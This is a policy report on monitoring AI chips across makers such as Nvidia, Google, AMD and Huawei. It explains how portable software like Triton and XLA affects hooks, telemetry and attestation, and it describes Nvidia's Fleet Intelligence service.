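# Monitoring AI Compute When Chips Come from Many Makers and Software Runs on All of Them

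## How AI chips and their software are monitored

Monitoring AI compute means tracking where the specialised chips that train and run AI systems are located, who uses them and what they compute. Governments want this information to enforce export controls and check that developers obey rules on large models. Cloud companies already collect some of it to bill customers and catch fraud.

AI hardware is a physical good and is easier to govern than data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy and hard to trace. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that explain why. Large AI projects need so many chips and so much electricity that outsiders can detect them. Sellers can refuse to supply chips. Regulators can measure computing power in operations per second. A small number of companies control the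 supply. Many monitoring schemes depend on even greater concentration, because they work only with chips from Nvidia, the largest maker.

Legal rules on training compute have so far largely relied on trusting developers to report it accurately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to verify them.

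### Accelerators and clusters

An accelerator is a chip specialised for AI arithmetic, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. It does thousands of calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. Nvidia and AMD sell graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for video games. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do a narrower range of work than GPUs, and Huawei makes the Ascend line in China.

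Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by running examples through the model and adjusting the parameters after each batch. One accelerator is far too slow to train a large model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. An Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and real training might reach 40% of that. At that rate, one H100 would need about 400 years to reach the EU threshold, and 5,000 would need about a month.

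Memory is the other constraint. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Storing the model takes at least 13 chips, and training needs several times more memory for intermediate results.

Developers therefore split the work across a cluster, a group of accelerators that operates as a single system. Each chip handles a slice of the data or of the model, and the chips exchange results at every step, so they need fast links and usually sit close together. Google's Ironwood TPU comes in pods of 9,216 linked chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. Whole sites are much larger. *Methodology*, the notes to the research group Epoch AI's database of chip sales, estimates that Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, held roughly 714,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025.

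### The layers from program to cloud account

Eleven layers of software, hardware and contract connect a developer's program to the place where it runs. To multiply two matrices, a small part of training, the developer writes a line of model code that calls an operation from a framework such as PyTorch. A compiler works out how a particular chip should carry out the operation and picks or generates a kernel, a small program that does the multiplication. The driver, the chip maker's software on the host computer, sends the kernel to the chip. The firmware, the maker's software on the chip itself, manages start-up and security keys, and the silicon does the arithmetic. Several chips share a server, a network joins the servers, and a building supplies power and cooling. A developer who rents the cluster gets access through a cloud account.

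| Layer | What it does | Monitoring at this layer |
|---|---|---|
| Model code | Defines the model and its training | Training records; repeating part of a declared run |
| Framework | Supplies standard operations | Logs of the training run |
| Compiler | Translates operations for one kind of chip | Little in current proposals |
| Kernels | Carry out single operations on the chip | Little directly, but kernels shape the power and memory patterns that sensors pick up |
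| Driver | Connects the host computer to the chip | Software that collects telemetry, the chip's measurements of itself |
| Firmware | Runs the chip from within | Attestation, a signed statement of the chip's identity and firmware; licences that can expire |
| Silicon | Does the arithmetic | Counters of operations and memory traffic; secret keys |
| Server | Houses several accelerators | Power sensors; a separate security processor |
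| Network | Carries data between servers | Traffic measurements; signal delay as a clue to location |
| Building | Supplies power and cooling | Electricity meters, satellite images, inspectors |
| Cloud account | Gives a customer access | Know-your-customer checks, billing records |

Export licences fall outside the table, because they apply to the sale, before anyone installs the chip.

The layers from compiler to silicon differ between makers. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, and AMD's equivalent, ROCm, do similar jobs, but AMD tells developers that the two sets of tools "are not directly interchangeable", as Hindustan Times noted. Portability layers such as PyTorch hide much of that difference from developers by producing separate instructions for each kind of chip. They don't help a regulator inspect the driver, the firmware or the silicon, so the regulator needs a separate arrangement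 for each accelerator family, meaning the chips of one maker that share a design, a driver and a set of keys.

Monitoring is also most ready in the outer layers. Ansari rated cloud providers' billing and usage records and coarse monitoring of electricity use as deployable now, and expected customer checks in the near term. Metering inside the chip still needs research and development. The H100 has counters for operations, memory accesses and power, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an operator can access them through the firmware. A regulator who trusts the operator could use these counters, but Ansari judged them the weakest of the on-chip designs against an operator who wants to cheat.

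### How much of the world's computing power is Nvidia's

The latest shares by maker cover shipments from April to June 2026. They are Epoch AI's estimates, as Hindustan Times reported them in November.

| Maker | Share of computing power shipped | Main basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 62.5% | Nvidia's revenue divided by estimated prices |
| Google (TPU) | 25.4% | Revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips, divided by modelled prices |
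| Amazon (Trainium) | 4.6% | Amazon's statements on volume, known sites and analysts' figures |
| AMD | 4.1% | AMD's revenue divided by estimated prices |
| Huawei (Ascend) | 3.2% | Outside analysts' estimates of volume |

To add up unlike chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's peak)

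Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The ratio comes from the chips' specifications, and actual speed varies with the workload.

The chip counts are uncertain too. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals span about a factor of two, and its central estimates have differed from two chip makers' own figures. Epoch AI first estimated Amazon's Trainium2 total at 2.5 million, and Amazon then announced 1.4 million. For Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the model gave 2.54 million chips up to October 2025, while Nvidia's figure was 3 million. An error as large as the Amazon one would change Nvidia's share of the 2026 total by only a percentage point or two, because Amazon's part is small, but an error in the Google figure would matter more.

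Nvidia looks larger by other measures. The New York Times has put its share of the chips in big AI projects at about 90%. Its data-centre revenue reached $89 billion in the three months to July 2026, while Broadcom earned $16.7 billion from AI chips in the three months to August. Revenue is a poor guide to computing power, though, because Google buys chips of its own design from a supplier at a low price. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $12,000 for a TPU v7, while an H100, with less than half the rated speed, has sold for around $25,000.

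A chipmaker's share of computing capacity also depends on the type of work. Epoch AI has modelled how many requests each chip could serve at once when AI agents work on long tasks, which depends on memory and links between chips as well as raw speed. The Russian technology site iXBT summarised the results in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of this capacity by mid-2026 but only 50% of peak computing power. In a check with a real AI model, Kimi K3, however, Nvidia's GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput.

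Nvidia leads on all these measures, but none of them justifies treating it as the whole market. A monitoring scheme that covered only its chips would have missed more than a third of the computing power that the five makers shipped in the spring of 2026. That share may have grown since. Josh You estimated in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that TPU shipments rose to about 800,000 chips in the third quarter, with twice the computing power of the second quarter's shipments. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the total computing power sold per quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend held, a rough calculation puts TPUs at about 40% of the third quarter's total, though a strong quarter for Nvidia would lower that figure.

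The chips missed by monitoring only Nvidia hardware are also concentrated among a few owners. Google held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total and more than any other company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes almost 4 million of these to TPUs. An Nvidia-only scheme would therefore miss most of Google's computing power.

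Nvidia accounted for 55% of AI cards shipped in China and Huawei for nearly 20%, according to figures from the market researcher IDC cited by Tom's Hardware. Those figures count weak and strong chips equally. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that, measured by rated speed, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia within the past year as China's main source of AI computing power. Chinese buyers are a main target of US export controls, so a monitoring scheme that needs Nvidia's help is weakest in the country the US government most wants to monitor.

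Chip manufacturing is more concentrated than chip design. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need. Inspectors who counted chips at these factories would cover Nvidia and most of its rivals. They would miss chips made in China for Huawei, and they would not learn what happens to a chip after it leaves the factory.

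### Where, who and what for

Monitoring a chip means finding out where it is, who uses it, and what they use it for. Evidence that establishes one of these often doesn't establish the others.

A chip's location is hard to establish even when its owner is known. Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or to owners it could not name. The data centres it had identified housed only 15% of the 20.2 million chips, though it had looked only for large sites and a more thorough search would find more.

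Customs records provide a coarser breakdown, by country. According to Epoch AI, they suggest that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there.

The company that owns AI chips is often not the one that uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. But OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in December 2025, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). SpaceX trains its own models and also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Even a perfect register of owners would not record these rentals. National ownership figures can omit them too. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but this excludes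 smuggled chips and the capacity those companies rent abroad.

It is even harder to determine what a chip is being used for, because the same accelerator can train a model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon. Reported figures indicate that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve users. A satellite image of a data centre it rents could not reveal that split. To find out what a chip is computing, a monitor has to measure the chip's activity, inspect the developer's records or rely on what the developer says.

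### Two tests for every mechanism

Here, a monitoring mechanism survives if it still works both when some of the chips come from makers outside the scheme and when a developer moves a program from one maker's chips to another's.

The maker test is whether the mechanism needs the chip maker's cooperation or its keys. Attestation does, because the maker builds a secret key into each chip, and a regulator can trust the chip's signature only if the maker vouches for that key. A regulator with such an arrangement with Nvidia learns nothing from a Google TPU until Google agrees to a similar one, and Huawei has little reason to agree to any with the US government. Measurements from outside the chip, such as power draw or network traffic, avoid this problem in principle. Koopmanschap and Barten suggested that they might cover chips without built-in security, but left open whether they would work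 in every case.

The program test is whether the mechanism depends on how the developer wrote the program. A cloud provider can check a customer's identity without knowing anything about the code. A classifier that recognises training from its pattern of power and memory use over time depends more on the program, because the same model compiled for another chip runs different kernels and may produce a different pattern.

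The two tests catch different kinds of failure. If a chip's maker stays outside an attestation scheme, the chip's report is missing, and a regulator who knows the chip exists can notice that it is missing. A classifier given an unfamiliar program can return a wrong answer with high confidence, which is harder to notice. Some mechanisms only partly fail, because engineers can adapt them to each accelerator family, though this takes extra work.

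A monitoring mechanism, such as an electricity meter, can work with any maker's chips and any program but still reveal little. Ansari noted that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and found no published study of how often a meter would raise false alarms.

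## Moving one training job between makers' chips

When a developer moves a training program from Nvidia's chips to another maker's, some of the layers between the program and the chip change and others stay the same. Monitoring that relies on an unchanged layer keeps working. Tracing a single matrix multiplication from the program to the chip shows which layers stay the same.

### One multiplication on several makers' chips

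Suppose a model multiplies two matrices, A and B, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Every entry of the result, C, is a sum of 4,096 products:

C(i, j) = A(i, 1) × B(1, j) + A(i, 2) × B(2, j) + … + A(i, 4096) × B(4096, j)

Each entry of C takes about 2 × 4,096 operations, and C has 4,096² entries, so the whole multiplication takes about 137 billion. In PyTorch, the developer writes this as `C = A @ B` for every supported chip.

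PyTorch can run the line in two ways. In its standard mode, it calls a ready-made kernel from the chip maker's own library, such as Nvidia's cuBLAS. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) explains that Huawei's chips need an add-on, torch_npu, which maps PyTorch's operations onto kernels in CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA.

PyTorch can also compile the program first. *How Nvidia's CUDA Monopoly In Machine Learning Is Breaking* (Patel, 2023) described the steps shortly before PyTorch 2.0 made them generally available. TorchDynamo, a part of PyTorch, records the program as a graph of operations and reduces PyTorch's 2,000 or more operators to about 250 basic ones. TorchInductor then reduces these to about 50 and fuses neighbouring operations into single kernels, so that the chip writes fewer intermediate results to memory. For GPUs, it generates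 the kernels in Triton, a Python-like language from OpenAI. By default, PyTorch still uses the chip maker's library for a large matrix multiplication, but developers can set it to time Triton kernels too and use the fastest.

A Triton kernel cuts C into tiles, 1,024 of them if each has 128 × 128 entries, and the GPU runs one copy of the kernel for each tile. Every copy loads strips of A and B, multiplies them piece by piece and adds up the products. The Triton compiler arranges this work to suit the target chip and translates it into the intermediate code of LLVM, an open-source compiler toolkit. For an Nvidia chip, LLVM turns that code into PTX, Nvidia's assembly language, and Nvidia's assembler turns the PTX into machine code. For an AMD chip, LLVM produces the machine code directly.

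Google's TPUs use a different compiler, XLA. It takes a graph of operations from PyTorch or JAX, Google's own framework. The whole multiplication is a single operation in this graph. XLA fuses it with neighbouring operations, sets the layout of the matrices in memory and generates instructions for the TPU's matrix unit, a grid of multipliers. Developers usually don't write a kernel. XLA can also compile the same graph for GPUs.

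| Step | Nvidia GPU | AMD GPU | Google TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model code | PyTorch | PyTorch | PyTorch or JAX |
| Graph of operations | TorchDynamo and TorchInductor | TorchDynamo and TorchInductor | XLA |
| Kernel | Triton or cuBLAS | Triton or AMD's library | XLA generates it |
| Translation to machine code | LLVM, then Nvidia's assembler | LLVM | Google's TPU compiler |
| Launch on the chip | Nvidia's driver | AMD's driver | Google's driver |

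Nvidia and AMD GPUs share the steps down to the Triton kernel, but a TPU shares little more than the model code with them. In every column, the machine code launches through the chip maker's driver, whichever compiler produced it.

### Who trains and who serves on several makers' chips

Developers find it easier to move serving (running a finished model for users) to another maker's chips than to move training. A fault in serving may affect only a few requests, while training ties thousands of chips together for weeks. Industry analyst Patrick Moorhead said in Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google* that switching chips remains difficult, particularly for training, and that only the biggest AI companies have the resources to do it.

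Anthropic trains its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. In its filing to go public, Anthropic described its chips as a "single, fungible pool" and said the flexibility took years to build, Mint reported. In October 2025, Anthropic was running Claude on a million Trainium2 chips. Most served users, but Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that Anthropic used some for training in the evening and paused those runs during the day.

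A company that trains on several makers' chips may still run each job on only one maker's. Anthropic's IPO filing doesn't show whether Anthropic does this. The filing put the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development and less than a third for serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026), but didn't break the bill down by chip.

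DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has got further with serving models than with training them on Huawei's Ascend chips. It already handles substantial traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, users waited a median of 277 milliseconds for the first word or word fragment of a reply, although DeepSeek reused stored results from earlier requests for most of the input. DeepSeek's published serving code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

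There is less evidence on training. A Huawei-led team post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to James's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (2026). Post-training adjusts a model that has already learned from a huge body of text, and usually needs far less computing power than the initial training. Feng wrote at the time, in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (2026), that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with serving but were struggling with training. DeepSeek now plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

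By July 2026, OpenAI had been running "GPT-class workloads" on AMD's new Helios racks for three months, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*. That phrase could refer to training, serving or both.

### Training one model on a mixed cluster

Combining different makers' chips within one job is harder, because the chips have to exchange results at every step. *MemX* (2026) distinguishes this from the older practice of mixing generations of Nvidia chips. Chips from different makers have different instruction sets, memory designs and links. Each maker also has its own communication library, such as Nvidia's NCCL and AMD's RCCL, and these can't work together across a mixed cluster. But *HetCCL* (2026) points out that the makers' servers all connect to one another through RDMA, which moves data directly between two machines' memories.

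Engineers can work around the incompatible libraries by splitting the model by layers, which is called pipeline parallelism. One group of chips computes the early layers and passes its output to the group that computes the later ones. If each group contains only one maker's chips, the heavy communication stays inside the groups, where the maker's own library works, and only simple transfers cross between makers.

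Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, trained two small models, LLaMA-8B and Qwen2-7B, across one server of eight Nvidia H200s and one of eight AMD MI325Xs. For LLaMA-8B, the AMD chips computed 15 of the 32 layers and the Nvidia chips computed the other 17. The mixed cluster reached 98.2% of the Nvidia server's speed on LLaMA-8B and 94.4% on Qwen2-7B. It had twice as many chips as the Nvidia server, so these figures make sense only as speeds per chip.

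Part of the gap arose because the AMD chips were slower, with the AMD server alone running about 1% slower than the mixed cluster on LLaMA-8B and 2% slower on Qwen2-7B. A rough calculation from these results suggests that two servers running separately would have processed only about 0.5% more data than the mixed cluster on LLaMA-8B, and about 2% more on Qwen2-7B. So mixing the chips slowed training very little. It did take engineering time, because training often hung during development and the team had to debug it extensively to make it stable. The test was small, with 16 chips and 500 training steps.

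Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory worked at a larger scale. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *H2*, trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 1,024 chips, with 256 of each of four types that they didn't name. They compared the mixed cluster with the four groups working separately:

speed ratio = data processed per second by the mixed cluster ÷ total processed per second by the four separate groups

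The result depended on the batch, the amount of text the model processes before each update of its parameters. The ratio was 104% with a batch of 8 million tokens (words or word fragments) and 77% with 2 million. The smaller batch spread the work of one 256-chip group over four times as many chips, which would slow a single-maker cluster too, so the 77% figure overstates how much mixing chips slows training. The 104% figure applies only if the larger batch suits the model.

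A mixed cluster can get more training done than its groups of chips would separately, because the early stages of a pipeline need more memory than the later ones. The team gave the early stages to the chips with the most memory, so the chips with less memory no longer had to recompute results that they couldn't store. In a test with 1,408 chips of two types, each training step took 26% longer with a uniform split of the work than with the tuned one.

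Developers using this system add one line to their PyTorch program, which still calls each maker's own libraries. The largest test joined 2,432 chips. The biggest sites have hundreds of thousands, so it is unclear whether mixing makers' chips would work as well in the largest training runs.

### What porting costs

Most of the work of porting a training job is in the layers below the model code, where engineers write kernels, tune them and test the result. Koska (2026), in *The Next Wave of AI Infrastructure Must Target Nvidia’s CUDA Moat*, claimed that teams can already train across CUDA, AMD's ROCm and newer chips "without changing a single line of application code". Koska, who runs a startup, gave no measurements, but the claim is nearly right for the model code, as the one-line change in Shanghai shows.

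Moving a model to another maker's chips now takes far less work, at least for serving. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had taken about three days to get Claude running on AMD's MI355X, and had ported or written almost all the kernels. Based on past experience, Anthropic would have expected the job to take dozens of engineers six to 12 months. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* noted that the three days covered one model and only prompt processing, the step in which a model reads its input before it replies. It also noted that Anthropic didn't say how the speed compared with Nvidia's chips.

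Other evidence supports this. In August 2025, AMD tested an AI agent on 30 kernels that experts had already written. It wrote 19 correctly, and these ran at 0.92 times the speed of the experts' versions on average. By July 2026, an AMD executive was saying that some AI-written kernels were better than the most carefully hand-tuned ones, though AMD has an interest in saying so. Philippe Tillet of OpenAI said that one engineer had confirmed within a few days that everything worked on OpenAI's new AMD racks.

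AI-written kernels still need testing on real chips, and *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) found that AMD's engineers had too few GPUs for this. Engineers also have to repeat some of the work for each new generation of chips. AMD's MI455X needs its own kernels because its instruction set is completely different from the MI355X's. New AI models create work even on Nvidia's chips. When DeepSeek released V4, SemiAnalysis, a research firm, had to repair some of Nvidia's serving software itself because it didn't handle the model well.

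Huawei's Ascend chips have needed more adaptation. vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, has a separate Ascend version, with large parts rewritten and some features missing, according to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which describes post-training DeepSeek-V4 on Ascend, calls kernel work on the 910C "fundamentally different" from CUDA work. The team built an AI agent to help with the kernel work.

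DeepSeek has tried to make its kernels more portable. It wrote many of V4's kernels in TileLang, a language similar in purpose to Triton, and checked them against hand-written CUDA kernels, aiming for bit-identical results, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). In September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend support for TileLang and for five of its own libraries, according to Shan and Patel's *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026). Older chips can still need hand-written code. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes custom kernels written to run a 284-billion-parameter model on four AMD MI250s, which are chips from 2021.

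Few developers publish how much speed they lose by porting, but the two-server experiment by Hu and colleagues gives some indication. AMD's MI325X is rated for about 30% more 16-bit operations per second than Nvidia's H200, but it trained the two models 3% and 8% more slowly. The share of rated speed that the AMD chips reached was therefore a quarter to a third lower than the share Nvidia's reached. Software is probably part of the reason, but the AMD chips also had slower links between them.

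### Which monitoring portable software defeats

Chip-level monitoring can still collect most of the information that chips report about themselves, even if any program can run on any chip. Triton and XLA replace the code that the chip runs but leave the driver and firmware in place, so an Nvidia chip running a Triton kernel can still report its power draw, temperature and memory use, and sign an attestation.

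Other makers' drivers also collect telemetry. Shan and Patel ran Huawei's own tool on an Ascend 950PR, and it listed the chip's power draw (203 watts), its temperature (56°C), its memory use and any programs running on it. These readings go to whoever operates the machine, so a regulator would need the operator or Huawei to pass them on.

In a mixed cluster, reports from one maker's chips therefore cover only part of a training run. In the LLaMA-8B experiment, Nvidia's chips computed 17 of the 32 layers, or 53%. If a developer divided a training run of 1.5 × 10^25 operations in the same way, the run would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25, but Nvidia's chips would do only about 8 × 10^24 of the operations. A regulator who received reports only from Nvidia's chips could wrongly conclude that the run was below the threshold.

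Portable software has a larger effect on how hard it is to leave monitored chips altogether. Suppose that porting a training job used to take 30 engineers nine months, at $500,000 a year each. That would have cost about $11 million, less than 5% of the price of 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each. The money would hardly have stopped a large developer, but the nine-month delay might have. If AI can do most of the work in days, both the expense and the delay largely disappear. Smaller developers, for whom $11 million is a serious expense, gain the most.

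A developer who wants to avoid monitoring still has to find enough unmonitored chips. Chow and Chen reported in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that DeepSeek had V4 running on Huawei's newest chips the day the model was released. But DeepSeek said it would have limited capacity to serve the model until Huawei shipped those chips in volume. In that case, chip supply limited DeepSeek more than software did.

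Some monitoring breaks because it relies on the layers that portable software replaces. The table compares a developer switching compilers on the same Nvidia chips with one moving to another maker's chips.

| Monitoring method | New compiler, same Nvidia chips | Another maker's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation by Nvidia's firmware | Works | No report |
| Telemetry from Nvidia's driver | Works | No report |
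| Hook in cuBLAS | Misses Triton kernels | No report |
| Hook in NCCL | Works if the program still uses NCCL | No report |
| Recognising Nvidia's kernels | May fail | Fails |
| Measuring traffic between servers | Works, though patterns may change | Works, though patterns may change |

A hook is code that records each call to a library. Each call to cuBLAS includes the sizes of the matrices, so a hook could calculate the number of operations and keep a running total. For the multiplication of A and B, it would add 137 billion operations. But Patel noted that Triton skips cuBLAS and generates PTX directly. If the developer used a Triton kernel, the hook would add nothing, even though the same Nvidia chip did the same arithmetic. A developer could therefore lower the recorded total without buying chips from another maker.

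A monitor could place the hook lower down, in the driver, where it would record every kernel launch. The launch request contains compiled code, the number of copies to run and some inputs, but no reliable label identifying the kernel as a matrix multiplication. Counters on the chip avoid this problem because they count the arithmetic itself, but each accelerator family has its own counters.

Hooks in communication libraries have a similar weakness. Nvidia chips exchange results through NCCL, so its calls could reveal how many chips are working on one job. AMD's chips use RCCL, and the system that Hu and colleagues built uses its own mechanism to send data between the makers' chips. A hook in NCCL would record the Nvidia half of that cluster as a separate, smaller job. Measurements on the network cards or switches would also cover the traffic between the two halves, because both use RDMA.

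Recognising kernels by their names, code or patterns of power use is the most fragile of these methods. A monitor could catalogue the kernels in Nvidia's libraries and look for the ones typical of training, but Triton, AMD and Huawei kernels wouldn't match the catalogue. It would also go out of date faster now that AI agents can write a full set of kernels in days.

Logs from PyTorch avoid most of these problems because PyTorch runs on top of each maker's own software. One logging tool could record the operations in a training run on Nvidia, AMD or Huawei chips. But the developer can edit its copy of PyTorch or switch the logging off, so a regulator would need some other way to check that the logs are complete.

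## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence: reports from one maker's chips

A developer can edit PyTorch's logs but can't easily forge a statement signed with a key inside the chip. Nvidia collects these signed statements through Fleet Intelligence, a service that lists an operator's Nvidia GPUs, checks their firmware and records where they are. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI accelerators) outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence.

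### From the chip to the report

The operator installs an agent, a small program that runs on each server. According to Nvidia's *Architecture* page, the GPU passes measurements to Nvidia's driver, which sends them through an Nvidia library called NVML to DCGM, Nvidia's management program for data-centre GPUs. The agent reads power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory use and errors from DCGM. By default, it sends these readings to Nvidia's cloud service every minute, according to Nvidia's *Configuration* page.

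Nvidia (2026) published the agent's code under an open-source licence, so anyone can check what it collects and sends. But Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide shows that the agent depends on a proprietary DCGM package. Outsiders therefore can't inspect all the software that supplies the numbers.

Someone who controls the server could also alter these readings before they leave it. Attestation gives stronger evidence, though only about the chip's identity and firmware. It works in six steps:

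1. The agent gets a nonce, a random number for one-time use, from Nvidia's service.
2. The GPU measures its firmware and settings. Each measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the firmware changes.
3. The GPU signs the nonce and the measurements with a private key that never leaves the chip: signature = Sign(private key, nonce + measurements).
4. The agent sends this evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, with certificates that link the chip's key to Nvidia.
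5. The service checks the certificates, the signature and the nonce. It then compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia creates when it builds the firmware.
6. The service returns a pass or a fail, and the operator sees the result on a dashboard.

The nonce stops an operator from resending old evidence, and the certificates stop it from inventing a chip. Both would have helped in a 2026 case in which US prosecutors accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the alleged scheme used dummy server shells, and the real servers were moved on after inspections. An empty shell has no key, so it can't sign anything. Real servers could still leave after passing a check, so the check has to be repeated,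 and Fleet Intelligence runs it every 24 hours by default.

The service is free for GPU owners. The agent should use less than 1% of a server's processor time and less than 500 megabytes of memory, according to Nvidia's *Usage* page.

### What an auditor can rely on

An auditor would work from the inventory report, which the operator downloads. According to Nvidia's *Get inventory report* page, the report includes each server's GPU serial numbers, driver and firmware versions, public internet address, city, country and coordinates, and the result of its latest integrity check. It doesn't include power draw, how busy the chips are, or the names of the customers who rent them.

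Nvidia can sign the report so that a third party can verify it with a free tool. According to Nvidia's *Reports* page, a valid signature proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has changed it since. A signed report can still leave out chips, because the operator chooses which servers run the agent and can filter the report by site, group or tag before downloading it.

To find missing chips, the auditor needs a second list, such as Nvidia's sales records. If a neocloud bought 4,000 GPUs and the report contains 3,600 serial numbers, the neocloud has to explain the other 400. The count depends on accurate serial numbers. Nvidia has had to fix a fault that produced duplicates for its GB200 chips, according to the release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*. An operator can't hide a server by deleting it, because removed machines stay in the report with a removal date.

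Evidence of location is weaker than evidence of identity, because the attestation results contain no location. According to TRT World, an Nvidia official said in December 2025 that the software could estimate a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* said the result indicated which country a chip was in. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted that Nvidia hasn't specified how it will check locations for audits. If Nvidia relies on the internet address, an operator could use the agent's existing proxy setting to send its traffic through a proxy in another country.

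Operators have other controls that suit a maintenance tool better than an export-control system. They can turn attestation off, name the site each server belongs to, or disconnect the agent. These actions would leave signs in the report, such as an old date for the last integrity check, but an auditor would need a rule for treating them as violations.

What Fleet Intelligence can report also depends on the chip's age. At its general release, it covered three generations of Nvidia data-centre chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but attested only the last two. A later version added the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace generations, but only for monitoring. An H100, which is a Hopper chip, therefore appears in the inventory without signed proof of its identity. The H100 can already produce signed evidence for Nvidia's confidential-computing software, so Nvidia may be able to add attestation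 for it without new hardware.

Smugglers have traded these older chips. Tom's Hardware reported that C4ADS, a non-profit research group, identified $13.4 million worth of A100, H100 and AD102-series GPUs that moved through Asian trade routes between 2022 and 2025. Blackwell chips were new or not yet on sale for most of that period, so the mix of smuggled chips may have changed since.

A regulator that wanted to depend less on Nvidia could run its own verifier. Intel offers one for Nvidia GPUs as part of its Trust Authority service, but that verifier still gets reference values and certificate status from Nvidia, so Nvidia decides which chips and firmware count as genuine no matter who runs the check.

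### From optional tool to requirement

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an opt-in service for keeping GPUs healthy and busy. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs judged it unlikely to stop smuggling, since operators could decline to take part. Nvidia made it generally available on 11 May 2026, after trials with cloud companies including Lambda and IREN (Nvidia, 2026).

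By early November, companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. That status brings preferred access to Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia could push operators to enrol without any new law. Tom's Hardware noted at the time that Nvidia hadn't said whether existing partners would have to enrol.

The 30 November announcement extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States. It came just before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions from Congress about chips diverted to China. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery but hasn't disclosed penalties for operators that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

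The agent sends its data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, where the operator can view it. But Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software, according to Tom's Hardware. Under the new requirement, neoclouds must provide location information for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. TechRadar described Nvidia as verifying the chips during these audits, while TecnoAndroid described customers proving where their own chips are. Either way, the bureau would see evidence during audits rather than continuously.

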